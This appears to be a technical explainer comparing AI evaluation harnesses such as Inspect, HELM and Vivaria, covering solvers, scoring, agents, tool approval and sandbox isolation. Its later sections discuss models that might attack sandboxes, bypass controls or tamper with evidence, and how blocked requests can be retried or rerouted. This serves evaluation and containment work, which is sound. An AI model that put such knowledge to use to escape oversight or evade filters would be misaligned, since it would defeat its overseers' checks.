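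The evaluator can load an open model from a local folder of weights, including a model the team has trained further. With the Hugging Face provider, Inspect can also record the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while generating text. Another provider connects to TransformerLens, a library for studying and changing these internals, but doesn't support tool calls.

Inspect also supports log-probabilities. An evaluator can have the model write a single token, which the test ignores, and ask the server for the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. Two built-in scorers then calculate perplexity. This works through vLLM, or through Amazon's SageMaker if the server there uses vLLM. A separate provider, `vllm-completions`, sends raw text to base models. Inspect can therefore do some of lm-eval's traditional work, but it can't get probabilities from a company that withholds them.

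Inspect and lm-eval differ more in what they emphasize than in what they can do. To connect a new web service to lm-eval, a developer writes one function that builds the request and another, `parse_logprobs`, that reads the log-probabilities from the reply, according to EleutherAI's *API Model Backend*. In Inspect, generating a chat reply is the basic operation and log-probabilities are an optional setting.

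### Several models in one test

Some tests need more than one model. One may answer the questions while another grades the answers, or a second model may play an attacker who tries to get the first to misbehave. Inspect handles this with model roles, which are names such as `grader` or `red_team` that the user assigns to models when starting the run:

```bash
inspect eval security_guide.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6 \
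  --model-role grader=openai/gpt-6-luna
```

The built-in model-graded scorers look for a model in the `grader` role, so an evaluator can change the grader without editing the task. A user can define any number of roles and give each its own server, which helps with vLLM because a vLLM server runs only one model.

With vLLM, Inspect keeps only one server entry per base model name. If two roles use the same model on machines with different addresses, requests for both go to the first address. This is harmless when the grader and the model under test are different models. But an experiment comparing two server configurations of the same model would send every request to one of them, which could make the configurations look equally good.

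### Clients in HELM and completion functions in OpenAI Evals

HELM also keeps the model separate from the test. Its code defines a standard request, which contains the prompt and settings such as temperature and maximum length, and a Python class called a client converts the request for each service. This design gave HELM a common interface to open and closed models before Inspect's release. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) lists models from 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Inspect added an interface built for long conversations and tool calls, whereas the original HELM request carried one text prompt.

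OpenAI Evals connects a test to a model through a completion function, which takes a prompt and returns text. The test doesn't depend on how the function produces that text. The function may call a model once, or it may first search a set of documents or prompt the model to reason step by step. The user puts the function's name in the `oaieval` command where a model's name would otherwise go.

This is flexible enough for a developer to test a complete application, but it puts the model and the prompting method under one name. If a score improves, an evaluator may not be able to tell from the name whether the model got better or somebody improved the prompt. In Inspect, the provider handles the call to the model and the solver handles the prompting method, so an evaluator can change one and keep the other fixed.

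### What a common interface leaves unequal

An evaluator might expect two models to work under the same conditions if the command differs only in the model's name. Often they don't. Companies accept different settings, and the provider code has to drop or change whatever a service won't accept. The UK AI Security Institute documents many such cases in its copy from November 2026:

| What the evaluator asks for | Model or service | What happens |
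|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0 | Anthropic's models | Inspect leaves it out and logs a warning |
| Temperature of 0 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Inspect leaves it out, because the model uses fixed sampling |
| Low reasoning effort | Kimi K3 | Inspect sends "max" |
| No reasoning | Meta's Muse Spark | Inspect ignores the setting and logs a warning |
| A forced tool call | Muse Spark, or DeepSeek with reasoning on | Inspect sends "auto", so the model decides |

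Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and evaluators often set it to 0 to make answers more repeatable. They can no longer do this with Anthropic's models, so they may need more epochs to get a stable score. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. If an evaluator sets both Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model to "low", Kimi runs at its maximum. That could easily affect the ranking, and a results table that lists only the requested setting would show the wrong effort for Kimi.

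The same reasoning setting may not mean the same amount of reasoning in models from different companies. The evaluator therefore has to choose and report whether the models were given the same nominal setting, a similar budget of tokens or money, or the setting at which each performs best. Inspect supports all three options.

Refusals are a particular problem for safety tests, whose prompts often ask for dangerous information. By default, Inspect sets Google's adjustable content filters to their most permissive level. Anthropic's Claude 5 models have classifiers, separate programs that check requests and can block them. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may therefore mean either that the model doesn't know the answers or that a filter stopped it from giving them.

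Inspect marks blocked requests with `content_filter`, so an evaluator can count them separately. But when Muse Spark writes a refusal itself, the reply arrives as ordinary text, and the scorer has to recognise it. Meta also restricts access keys after repeated policy violations. While a key is restricted, streamed requests return a refusal for every prompt, even a harmless one. An evaluator who sends hundreds of dangerous prompts could trigger this restriction and mistake the refusals for extreme caution by the model.

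Users can set `--fallback-models` to send a request that Claude Fable 5 blocks to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the number of missing answers, but the final score then combines answers from two models. The option works only through Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's Bedrock, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the option, so the refusals remain.

Tools that run on the provider's side create further differences. Perplexity's Sonar model used to search the web on every request, but since Perplexity changed its interface, Sonar searches only if the test includes Inspect's `web_search()` tool. The model may therefore have been able to look up answers to factual questions in an old test but not in a new one. The host can also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 uses a newer set of computer-control tools on Anthropic's own service and an older tool on Bedrock. For Llama models on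 Azure, Inspect emulates tool calling by default, so results may differ from those on a host with built-in support.

HELM had similar trouble despite its policy of treating models equally. In its 2024 MMLU tests, Stanford CRFM used the same prompts for every model except Claude. Running an open model locally avoids the company's filters and hidden changes, but the choice of software can still cause small differences in output. EleutherAI warns that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's library, its reference, and provides a script for comparing the two.

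A provider can also serve a new model under an old model's name. DeepSeek retired `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026 but still accepts the name, and now answers those requests with V4.1 Flash. An evaluator who ran a test in August and repeated it in October with the same command would have tested two different models, with the same name in both logs.

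## Getting an answer: solvers and their counterparts

In Inspect, the solver contains the steps an evaluator uses to get an answer from the model. One evaluator might send only the question, while another adds an instruction, asks the model to check its reply and grades the second attempt. These differences can change the score even when the questions and the model are the same.

### The state that a solver changes

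A solver is a Python function that takes a `TaskState` object, changes it and returns it. The most important parts of the state are `messages`, which holds the conversation so far, and `output`, which holds the model's latest reply. The state also contains the tools the model may call, the sample's metadata and the original input, which stays available even after a solver rewrites the prompt.

Inspect also gives the solver a function called `generate`. It sends the conversation to the model, adds the reply to `messages` and stores it in `output`. A solver that only prepares the prompt never calls it. The built-in `generate()` solver does nothing else, as its source code in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation shows:

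```python
async def solve(state: TaskState, generate: Generate):
    return await generate(state)
```

The words `async` and `await` let Inspect work on other samples while this one waits for the model.

Every solver accepts and returns the same kind of object, so an evaluator can put several in a list, and Inspect runs them in order:

```python
solver=[
    system_message(SYSTEM_MESSAGE),
    generate(),
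    self_critique(),
]
```

Take the question about storing passwords from Inspect's practice dataset, and suppose the model's first answer is poor:

| After this step | New in the conversation | Messages | Output | Model calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The question | 1 | Empty | 0 |
| `system_message` | An instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would | 2 | Empty | 0 |
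| `generate` | The model's reply | 3 | "Hash them with SHA-256." | 1 |
| `self_critique` | A request for a better answer, and the new reply | 5 | "Answer: bcrypt, with a salt for each user." | 3 |

The last step, `self_critique`, makes two model calls. It first sends the question and the answer to a critic model, without the system message or the rest of the conversation. The critique might be that SHA-256 is fast, so an attacker with a stolen database can test guesses quickly. The solver then copies the question, the answer and the critique into a new user message and calls the tested model again. The scorer grades only the new answer, so this sample goes from wrong to right. A sample can also go from right to wrong if the critic model objects to a correct answer and the tested model changes it.

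By default the critic is the model under test, but the evaluator can choose another. A stronger critic may supply knowledge that the tested model lacks, in which case the score reflects both models. The default critic instructions also say that a good answer "NEVER refuses to answer". In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, that sentence would push the model to comply, so the evaluator should replace it.

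### A solver that branches

A list of solvers runs the same steps for every sample. If the next step should depend on the model's reply, the evaluator writes a custom solver. This is the one behind the capital-cities test, in which the model may ask for a hint:

```python
@solver
def use_hint_if_requested() -> Solver:
    async def solve(state: TaskState, generate: Generate) -> TaskState:
        state = await generate(state)
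        if state.output.completion.strip() == "NEED_HINT":
            hint = str(state.metadata["hint"])
            state.messages.append(
                ChatMessageUser(content=f"Hint: {hint}")
            )
            state = await generate(state)
        return state
    return solve
```

In this sample, the model has to name the capital of Australia, and the hint is that it starts with C and isn't Sydney or Melbourne. If the model replies "Canberra", the solver returns after one call. The outer function is for accepting settings, although this solver has none. `@solver` makes Inspect record the solver's name and settings in the log.

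Small decisions in this code affect the score. The solver gives a hint only if the reply is exactly `NEED_HINT`, ignoring surrounding whitespace, so a model that writes "NEED_HINT, please" gets no hint and fails the question. The test's scorer gives "Canberra" the same mark with or without the hint. An evaluator who wants to distinguish the two cases can have the solver write its own score into the state, and Inspect reports it beside the scorer's.

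A solver can also set the state's `completed` field to true, which makes Inspect skip the remaining solvers for that sample.

### Chaining, replacing and sharing solvers

The `chain()` function combines several solvers into one, which can be used anywhere a single solver can. Their order matters because rewriting the prompt doesn't change a reply the model has already given. The built-in `prompt_template()` solver edits the message that Inspect calls `user_prompt`. An older copy of the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* describes this as the first user message, while the current documentation describes it as the last. The difference matters only in dialogues with more than one user message.

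A user can replace a task's whole solver from the command line, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends for trying out other elicitation techniques:

```bash
inspect eval ctf.py --solver=ctf_agent -S attempts=5
```

Here an agent replaces a simpler solver, and `-S` sets one of the agent's parameters. Replacing the solver removes everything the old one did, including its system message. If a step belongs to the test itself, such as a prompt built from each sample's metadata, the task author can put it in the task's `setup`, which Inspect runs whichever solver the user picks.

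Developers can also distribute solvers in Python packages for use in different tests, as with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s collection of jailbreaks. For tests in the public Inspect Evals collection, AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises against writing a custom solver when a built-in one is sufficient. Using built-in solvers also helps readers, who only have to learn once what a solver such as `self_critique()` does.

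Older examples have a `plan` where current ones have a `solver`. In early versions of Inspect, a `Plan` was a separate object that held the solvers and, from 28 April 2024, an optional cleanup function. Version 0.3.29 let users swap the plan from the command line. Two versions later, the developers deprecated `Plan` in favour of solvers joined with `chain()`, according to *Inspect-ai*, a copy of the release notes published by the software security company Safety. Both versions came out after 6 September 2024, the date of version 0.3.26 in the UK AI Security Institute's changelog. The cleanup function now belongs to the task. Allaire's slides still used the word "plan" in 2025.

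### Adapters, templates and completion functions

In HELM, this step is called adaptation. HELM assembles a finished prompt from the adapter specification, like the one in the `passwords` example, and sends it to the model. The lm-eval template works similarly. For a few-shot test, the harness fills in the template for each solved example, adds the correct answer and places the result before the real question. In both harnesses, a prompt can include an instruction to reason before answering, but neither design has a natural place for a critic or a hint, because the prompt is complete before the model replies.

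OpenAI's completion functions are more flexible. A developer can call a model several times inside one, so OpenAI Evals supported a good deal of elicitation before Inspect came out.

The function received a prompt somebody had already written, either as plain text or as a list of chat messages, according to *The Completion Function Protocol*, Spice AI's copy of OpenAI's documentation. This was a weakness because, as OpenAI found, test authors wrote prompts that favoured one kind of solver over others. Someone who developed a test with chat models, for instance, tended to use wording that worked best for chat models. Thought Eddies (2024), a developer's log, quotes OpenAI giving this as its reason for moving to "solvers", which let the author describe the task and leave the prompting to the solver.

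| Harness | What produces the answer | Can a later prompt depend on an earlier reply? |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | A template with solved examples | Not with the standard request types |
| HELM, original design | An adapter that builds one prompt | No |
| OpenAI Evals, completion function | A function that receives a written prompt | Yes, inside the function |
| OpenAI Evals, solver | A solver that receives a task state | Yes |
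| Inspect | One or more solvers that change a `TaskState` | Yes |

The log entry dates from 31 March 2024, so OpenAI had solvers by then at the latest. Inspect's changelog begins three weeks later, on 21 April, but its repository dates from November 2023, so the dates alone don't show who influenced whom. However, in a July 2024 copy of Inspect's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute credits OpenAI Evals with introducing solvers and task states, and describes Inspect's solvers as "an evolution of this core design". The acknowledgement, which is no longer on the current solvers page, didn't mention HELM or lm-eval, so there is no comparable basis for tracing Inspect's solvers to either of them.

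### Equal conditions or best effort

HELM and Inspect differ most in who controls the prompt. HELM's developers standardized the prompting procedure so that differences in prompting could not explain differences in scores. If one model gets a carefully tuned prompt and another gets the bare question, a five-point gap between their scores may come entirely from the prompt.

But the same prompt can suit one model much better than another, as Biderman and colleagues showed by comparing prompt styles. OpenAI's complaint about prompts that favour chat models describes the same bias. A fixed procedure therefore shows how models compare under that procedure, but the ranking may change under another. The comparison is still useful, especially for someone who plans to use the models in a similar way.

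The argument for Inspect's flexibility is strongest in safety testing. If a government wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, a low score with a plain prompt is little reassurance when a determined user could do much better with tools and several attempts. Fixed formats can badly understate ability. An evaluator who had seen only the lower of GPT-NeoX-20B's two ARC-Easy scores would have concluded that the model knew almost no school science.

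Freedom to choose the solver has its own problems. If a company spends a month on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the comparison will mostly measure the difference in effort. Reporting the best of several results also inflates the score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten solvers on 100 questions, and each would get 80% right in the long run. The standard error is about four points, so if the scores varied independently, the highest would average about 86%. Because the solvers answer the same questions, their scores would be partly correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The usual remedy is to choose the solver on one set of questions and report its score on another.

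More effort can't prove that a model lacks an ability, either. If every solver fails, somebody else may still find one that works.

A fixed procedure seems the better default for ranking models, while trying to get the best performance from each model seems better for deciding whether one is dangerous. Inspect allows both, since an evaluator can run one solver on every model and then look for the best solver for each. HELM has the advantage of treating models equally by default, whereas Inspect users have to set this up themselves. When the budget allows, a research team should publish both the shared-solver and best-solver scores.

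For two solver-based results to be comparable, each team has to report:

- the solver's code, with the version of its package, and any `setup` step
- every parameter, including prompts and settings left at their defaults
- any other model the solver called, such as a critic
- the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on time or tokens
- the tested model's exact name and generation settings
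- the versions of the task, the scorer and Inspect
- for a best-effort score, how many solvers the team tried and on which questions.

A solver's name doesn't identify its code, because two packages can use the same name for different solvers. Built-in solvers can also change. On 28 April 2024, Inspect's developers changed the default templates of `chain_of_thought()` and `self_critique()` so that the model would give its answer on a separate last line. In August 2024 they doubled the default limit on a reply from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A model that reasons at length could be cut off under the old limit but finish under the new one, even with the same task file.

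### When the scorer depends on the solver

Inspect separates the solver from the scorer so that an evaluator can change one without changing the other. Multiple-choice questions are an exception. The `multiple_choice()` solver puts the lettered options into the prompt and calls the model, but according to Husain it also matches the letter in the reply to an option, which is part of the grading. The `choice()` scorer completes the grading. The UK AI Security Institute tells authors always to use the two together, and its *inspect ai.scorer* describes `choice()` as "required by the multiple_choice solver".

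Suppose a user runs the `passwords` test but replaces `multiple_choice()` with `generate()`. The model gets the question "Which of these should a website use to store passwords?" without any options, because the task keeps them in a separate field. It might well reply "bcrypt", which is correct, but the `choice()` scorer expects a lettered answer, so the model would probably get no credit. The scorer raises an error when a sample has no options, but this sample has four, so that check wouldn't catch the mistake.

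An early user raised the general problem in a 2024 GitHub issue, asking whether the scorer should be independent of what was then called the plan. The UK AI Security Institute has since set a rule for Inspect Evals in its *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*. Users should, as far as reasonably possible, be able to replace parts without breaking the task, and task authors should document any link between parts that they can't avoid. The link between `multiple_choice()` and `choice()` arguably meets this standard, since the documentation mentions it several times, but someone who changes the solver from the command line without reading the task can still miss it.

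The same thing can happen with any scorer that looks for a particular format. In a mathematics example in Inspect's documentation, the prompt asks the model to put its answer on a last line beginning with "ANSWER:", and the scorer marks a reply without that line as incorrect. If another solver leaves out the request, correct solutions are marked incorrect. Putting the request in `setup` would prevent this. Some models ignore the request even when it is there. In August 2024, Inspect began marking multiple-choice replies without a readable answer as incorrect instead of raising an error. The developers noted that Llama 3 and 3.1 models often produced such replies. These models' scores therefore partly measured whether they followed the format.

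This mismatch is less likely in HELM and lm-eval, where the author defines the prompt and the grading together and the user normally runs both. But the user then can't easily try a different way of getting the answer.

An Inspect solver also has access to information that should be hidden from the model. The `TaskState` includes the target, and a solver can call the scorer partway through a sample to decide whether to continue. This makes sense when an agent is searching for a hidden string, since a few extra guesses will hardly ever find it. But on a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If the solver uses the score to allow up to three guesses, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, even if the model sometimes repeats a wrong answer.

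## Testing agents: tools, sandboxes and outside agents

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver is an agent that lets the model run commands until it finds the flag. The evaluator chooses the agent's loop, the tools, the number of tries and the computer the commands run on, and each choice can change the score.

### One challenge from start to finish

The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation has a task based on InterCode, a benchmark whose flags look like `picoCTF{...}`. Without the imports, the prompt and the function that reads the data, it is:

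```python
@task
def intercode_ctf(attempts=3, message_limit=30):
    return Task(
        dataset=read_dataset(),
        solver=react(
            prompt=AGENT_PROMPT,
            tools=[bash(), python()],
            attempts=attempts,
        ),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=message_limit,
    )
```

The `react()` function is a ready-made agent. Suppose the flag for one sample is in a text file on the machine. A short run would go like this:

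1. Inspect starts a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, and copies the challenge's files into it.
2. `react()` sends the model the challenge, the instructions and a description of each tool. It adds some default text to the author's prompt, which tells the model to reason before acting and to call a tool named `submit()` when it has an answer.
3. The model replies that it will search the files, and requests `bash` with the command `grep -r picoCTF .`.
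4. The `bash()` tool passes the command to the container, which runs it and returns the line with the flag.
5. Inspect adds this output to the conversation, and `react()` calls the model again.
6. The model calls `submit()` with the flag. The `includes()` scorer finds the target in the submitted text and marks the sample correct.

Harder challenges need many rounds of commands and results. Each round adds at least two messages, one from the model and one with the output. The system prompt and the challenge take up two messages, so a limit of 30 leaves room for about 14 commands if the model sends them one at a time. Evaluators can also limit tokens, time and cost.

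`react()` implements ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents, because the developers find it surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that does better across varied tasks. They give no measurements there, so evaluators should check this on their own tasks.

Some agents have no `submit()` tool and stop as soon as the model makes no tool call. This would end the run too early when a model describes a command without calling the tool, as sometimes happens. `react()` then prompts the model to continue or submit its answer. In July 2024, the UK AI Security Institute described a simpler loop that ended when the tool calls stopped, and anyone who wanted to prompt the model to continue had to write that code themselves. A model that stopped halfway could therefore fail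 under the old loop but succeed under the new one.

A long run can also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. By default, `react()` then ends the run and logs the reason. Users can instead set it to drop about 30% of the conversation or replace older parts with a summary. Dropping messages can keep the conversation below its message limit, so the agent may run much longer than the limit suggests.

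Another setting, `retry_refusals`, resends a request that a provider's filter has blocked. A request close to the filter's threshold may get through on a later try. This could raise the score on a test of dangerous abilities, so a research team should report the setting and the number of tries.

### Several tries at one flag

The tutorial's task allows three attempts, while `react()` allows one by default. After each submission, `react()` calls the task's scorer, and if the answer is wrong and attempts remain, the model can continue.

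If a model finds the flag in 30% of independent attempts, its chance of finding it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The score more than doubles although the model is the same. A published result therefore has to include the number of attempts, and results based on different numbers of attempts shouldn't go into the same ranking.

Attempts in `react()` aren't independent, though, so the true chance can be higher or lower than 65.7%. The model keeps the conversation, the files it has created and the feedback that its last answer was wrong. This may help it find the flag, or it may keep following the same mistaken idea. All the attempts share one message limit, so a model that uses 26 of its 30 messages before its first submission has little room for another search.

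Even with independent tries, the formula doesn't work on an average over different challenges. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each challenge in one half of the set and never solves any in the other half. Its average for a single try is 30%, but with three tries it solves 93.6% of the easier half and none of the harder half, or 46.8% overall.

An evaluator can get independent tries by running several epochs, each of which starts every sample again with a new conversation and a new container. The Alignment Forum post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an experiment of this kind, in which nine models, run as ReAct agents in Inspect, made 10 attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, for a total of 6,390 samples. Repeated runs let an evaluator estimate the success rate on each task and calculate from it the chance of success in two or three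 tries. An evaluator can't work back from a final `attempts=3` score to the single-try success rate, because the score doesn't show how often the first answer was right.

Attempts with feedback are still realistic for some work. UK AISI gives the example of an engineer who tries several times to fix a bug, running tests after each try to see whether the fix worked. Such attempts are less realistic when a wrong answer would do damage or alert somebody.

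### Tools and who approves them

Inspect's built-in tools include `bash()` for shell commands, `python()` for code, a text editor, web search and a tool for controlling a computer with a mouse and keyboard. There is also `todo_write()`, with which an agent can keep a list of steps. Evaluators can add their own tools as Python functions. This one, which follows the pattern of an example in UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, counts the lines in a file:

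```python
@tool
def count_lines():
    async def execute(path: str):
        """Count the lines in a text file.

        Args:
            path: Location of the file
        """
        reply = await sandbox().exec(["wc", "-l", path])
        if not reply.success:
            raise ToolError(reply.stderr)
        return reply.stdout

    return execute
```

The text between the triple quotes describes the tool to the model. If the model tries to read a file that doesn't exist, it gets the error message and can try another file. If Inspect loses its connection to the container, it ends the sample with an error instead of reporting the problem to the model. This helps keep infrastructure failures from counting as the model's mistakes.

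Tools can also come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that list their tools and run them on request through a standard protocol. An evaluator can use an existing server without rewriting its tools for Inspect. Inspect handles each call to a local server, while the model's provider calls a remote server as it generates a reply.

For risky tools, an evaluator can require approval before each call. The option `--approval human` makes Inspect ask a person about every call. A configuration file can restrict this to certain tools:

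```yaml
approvers:
  - name: human
    tools: ["bash", "python"]
  - name: auto
    tools: "*"
```

Here a person reviews shell commands and Python code, and Inspect approves everything else automatically. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approver can approve a call, change its arguments, reject it, pass it to the next approver or end the sample. The human reviewer can't change arguments because the interface has no way to enter them, but a custom approver written in Python can. It might approve commands such as `ls` and `cat` automatically and pass all others to a person.

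People can't review every command by hand in a test with thousands of samples. Rejecting a command can also change the result, because Inspect reports the rejection to the model, which may then try something else. An approver sees a command before it runs, and a harmless-looking command can start a script with effects that aren't visible in the request. Inspect can't review the calls that a provider makes to a remote MCP server, so it raises an error if an evaluator combines such a server with an approval policy.

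### What runs inside the sandbox

Inspect runs the Python code of the `count_lines()` tool in the same process as the rest of the evaluation, and runs only the `wc` command in the container. The loop, the scorer, the calls to the model and the access keys for the model's provider also stay outside the container. An agent that reads every file in its container therefore won't find the keys unless the evaluator has put a copy there.

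UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for keeping the agent's code outside the sandbox, since every command then comes from outside and nothing starts in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. This design also makes parts easier to replace. For example, an evaluator can move the same agent from a container on a laptop to a cluster by changing the sandbox setting.

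The protection covers only what happens in the sandbox. A container without network access can't reach the internet, but a custom tool's Python code can, because it runs on the evaluator's machine. The container's network settings don't affect the built-in `web_search()` tool either. An evaluator therefore has to check each tool as well as the container to work out what an agent can reach.

UK AISI built the toolkit because it found the existing sandboxes too limited. Some could run Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit has parts for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, and a guide that considers isolation in three respects:

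- tooling: which tools the model has and whether it can run code
- host: how well the sandbox protects the machine that runs it
- network: which other systems the agent can contact.

An agent's needs for a shell, outside information and host protection can vary separately. An agent that answers questions by searching the web needs outside information but no shell. A capture-the-flag agent needs a shell but often no internet access, and if its task is especially risky, the host needs stronger protection.

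### Local, Docker, Kubernetes and virtual machines

UK AISI lists two built-in sandbox types and six in separate packages. The main options differ as follows:

| Option | Where commands run | What it isolates | What remains open or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `local` | On the evaluator's machine, under the same user account | Nothing | The evaluator's files and network |
| Docker | In containers on one machine | Files and processes, and by default the network | The kernel, the core of the host's operating system |
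| Kubernetes | In containers on a cluster | Files and processes, usually away from the evaluator's machine | The kernel of each cluster machine, unless the cluster adds another layer; network access depends on its settings |
| Virtual machine | In a complete operating system on simulated hardware | Files, processes and the kernel | The physical hardware and the software that manages the machines; network access depends on the settings |

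Despite being called a sandbox, `local` provides no isolation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts it to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

With Docker, each sample gets its own environment, so one agent can't change another's files. An evaluator can also put several containers in one sample, such as a machine for the agent and a target called `victim`. If the evaluator supplies no configuration, Inspect starts a standard Python container with its network off. By default, it also prevents containers from writing to the evaluator's own folders.

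An evaluator can give an agent internet access by accident when writing a custom Docker Compose file, which describes a set of containers. Even if the evaluator only wants to give the agent more memory, the custom file replaces the one Inspect would have generated, including the line that turns the network off. Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so the evaluator has to add `network_mode: none` to the new file. Otherwise, the agent could look up answers, and the evaluator might only notice from an unusually high score.

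Like datasets, container images can change between runs. A name such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to a newer image after an update, so the same task may run with different software a few months later. Specifying the image by its digest, a code calculated from its contents, ensures that every run uses the same image.

Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. It suits more complex environments and large runs, and can start and stop containers as demand changes. For people without a cluster, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects Inspect to the cloud services Daytona and Modal, while Inspect itself runs on the user's machine. Using a cloud service protects the evaluator's computers, but it also puts the test's files on another company's systems, which may rule it out for secret material.

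A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so it separates the agent from the host more strongly than an ordinary container. UK AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk evaluations and also has a package for virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 service. Virtual machines generally use more memory and take longer to start, so they would be wasteful for simple coding questions.

When UK AISI released the toolkit, it said it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, although it was also researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. If a model may try to get around its controls, the institute now advises considering stronger isolation than default Docker, such as a virtual machine or gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel.

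The sandboxes seem to have been an important reason other organisations adopted Inspect. According to the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research said that secure agent sandboxes and tools for interpreting results "would take us months to build ourselves". This helps explain why Apollo switched despite its concerns about types. The institute also helped METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt its sandbox packages.

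### A person in place of the model

A score of 40% on security challenges is easier to interpret if the evaluator knows how a human expert would score. Inspect's `human_cli` agent replaces the model with a person but keeps the dataset, sandbox and scorer. The person logs in to the container, reads the instructions and uses commands to pause work or submit an answer. As UK AISI's *Human Agent* explains, Inspect records the terminal session by default, so the evaluator can see how the person solved the task.

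Since the human agent is also a solver, the evaluator can select it with `--solver` without changing the task file. This avoids a common weakness of human baselines, where people get different files or grading than the model does. The conditions still differ, because a limit of 30 messages has no obvious equivalent for a person at a terminal, and people bring their own experience and may get tired. A fair comparison should include how much time the participants had and who they were.

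### Outside agents and the bridge

Many people use models through ready-made agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These agents have their own loop, prompts and tools, and an evaluator may want to test a model in one of them instead of in `react()`.

Inspect's agent bridge makes this possible by redirecting the agent's calls to the model. For example, when Claude Code runs in a container, it sends its requests to an address that it treats as Anthropic's. A small proxy program in the container receives each request and relays it to Inspect. Inspect calls the model under test with its own access key and returns the reply through the proxy. Claude Code then runs any commands itself, inside the container. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes this arrangement, in which the tested model can come from any provider. An evaluator could therefore run a Google model in both Claude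 Code and `react()` to see how much the agent affects the results.

The bridged agent may not behave exactly like the product that customers use. Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but through the bridge these calls go to the model under test unless the evaluator maps them to another. By default, the bridge also drops the agent's settings for temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length, because the agent's developers chose them for a different model. Dropping them makes sense for comparing models in the same agent. To measure the product itself, the evaluator should restore the original models and settings as far as possible.

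The sandbox bridge blocks web search by default, but the ready-made agents in Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly turn it on. The search runs at the model's provider, so it works even when the container has no network access. In a test based on picoCTF, a public competition, an agent with web search might find a published solution and copy the flag.

The bridge also makes the record of a run less reliable. With `react()`, Inspect runs each tool and records what happened. An outside agent runs its own tools in the sandbox, so Inspect's only record of what they did is what the agent reports in its next request to the model. The transcript still includes the model calls. When a model might tamper with evidence and the evaluator needs a reliable record of tool calls, UK AISI recommends a native agent such as `react()`.

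Approval also works differently for outside agents. Inspect reviews the model's reply before the agent receives it, so a rejected command never reaches the agent. An approval in the log means the agent had permission to run a command, but it may not have run it.

Another form of the bridge connects Python agents built with libraries such as LangChain. These agents run in Inspect's process, with access to the evaluator's files and network, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises against using this form with a model that may try to bypass controls. In July 2024, Inspect had no built-in bridge. UK AISI offered an example adapter for LangChain and warned that people might evaluate the wrong model if an agent used its own model connection.

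Developers are still fixing faults in the bridge. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the release of 31 October 2026 corrected one in which a limit meant for a single bridged agent ended the whole sample.

### Vivaria and the agent inside the container

METR had its own platform for agent tests, Vivaria, before it moved to Inspect. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024, last updated in August) describes two main differences in design.

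METR's staff started and examined runs in Vivaria through a shared web page or a command-line program, both connected to a few dedicated central servers. Inspect was mainly a command-line tool whose users ran tests themselves and shared the log files. A central server makes it easy for a team to see and comment on the same runs, while log files can be shared with anyone, including people without an account on the server. The institute also had internal tools for coordinating many copies of Inspect.

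Vivaria and Inspect also differed in where the agent ran. Vivaria ran the agent's whole program in the task's Docker container, where it could execute any code. Inspect kept the agent's program outside and sent individual commands into the sandbox. Vivaria's approach suits an existing agent built to run on the same machine as its files. Inspect's approach gives the harness more direct control over each tool call, but an existing agent may need changes to work that way. Inspect now supports both approaches through its sandbox bridge, and running Claude Code in a container is much like Vivaria's arrangement.

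In 2024, Vivaria had several features that Inspect lacked. Users could approve each action, or go back to an earlier point in a run, change the agent's settings and resume. It also had limits on tokens, cost, time and actions, and built-in support for agents that generate several possible actions and ask a model to choose. Inspect had shareable logs, a VS Code extension and direct support for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks.

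Inspect has since added tool-call approval, more kinds of limits and the human agent. An operator can also interrupt a running agent or send it a message, and UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains that Inspect records every such action in the transcript. This record matters because a hint from the operator can make a run succeed when it would otherwise have failed.

METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects, and METR is reducing work on new Vivaria features. METR doesn't give its reasons there. In its 2024 comparison, METR had already raised the possibility of turning Vivaria into a tool for coordinating Inspect runs, which suggests it didn't see Inspect's command-line design as a serious obstacle. METR's "task" corresponds roughly to an Inspect sample, and its "task family" to an Inspect task, which matters when comparing older METR results with Inspect's.

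### Agents in the earlier harnesses

When AISI released Inspect in May 2024, OpenAI Evals was the most adaptable to agents of the three earlier harnesses, because a completion function or solver could run tools between model calls. But the developer had to write the agent loop and set up a sandbox for running commands.

HELM's original design and lm-eval's standard requests did not support such a loop, since both harnesses prepare the whole prompt before the model replies. HELM's run specification also had no way to specify a sandbox.

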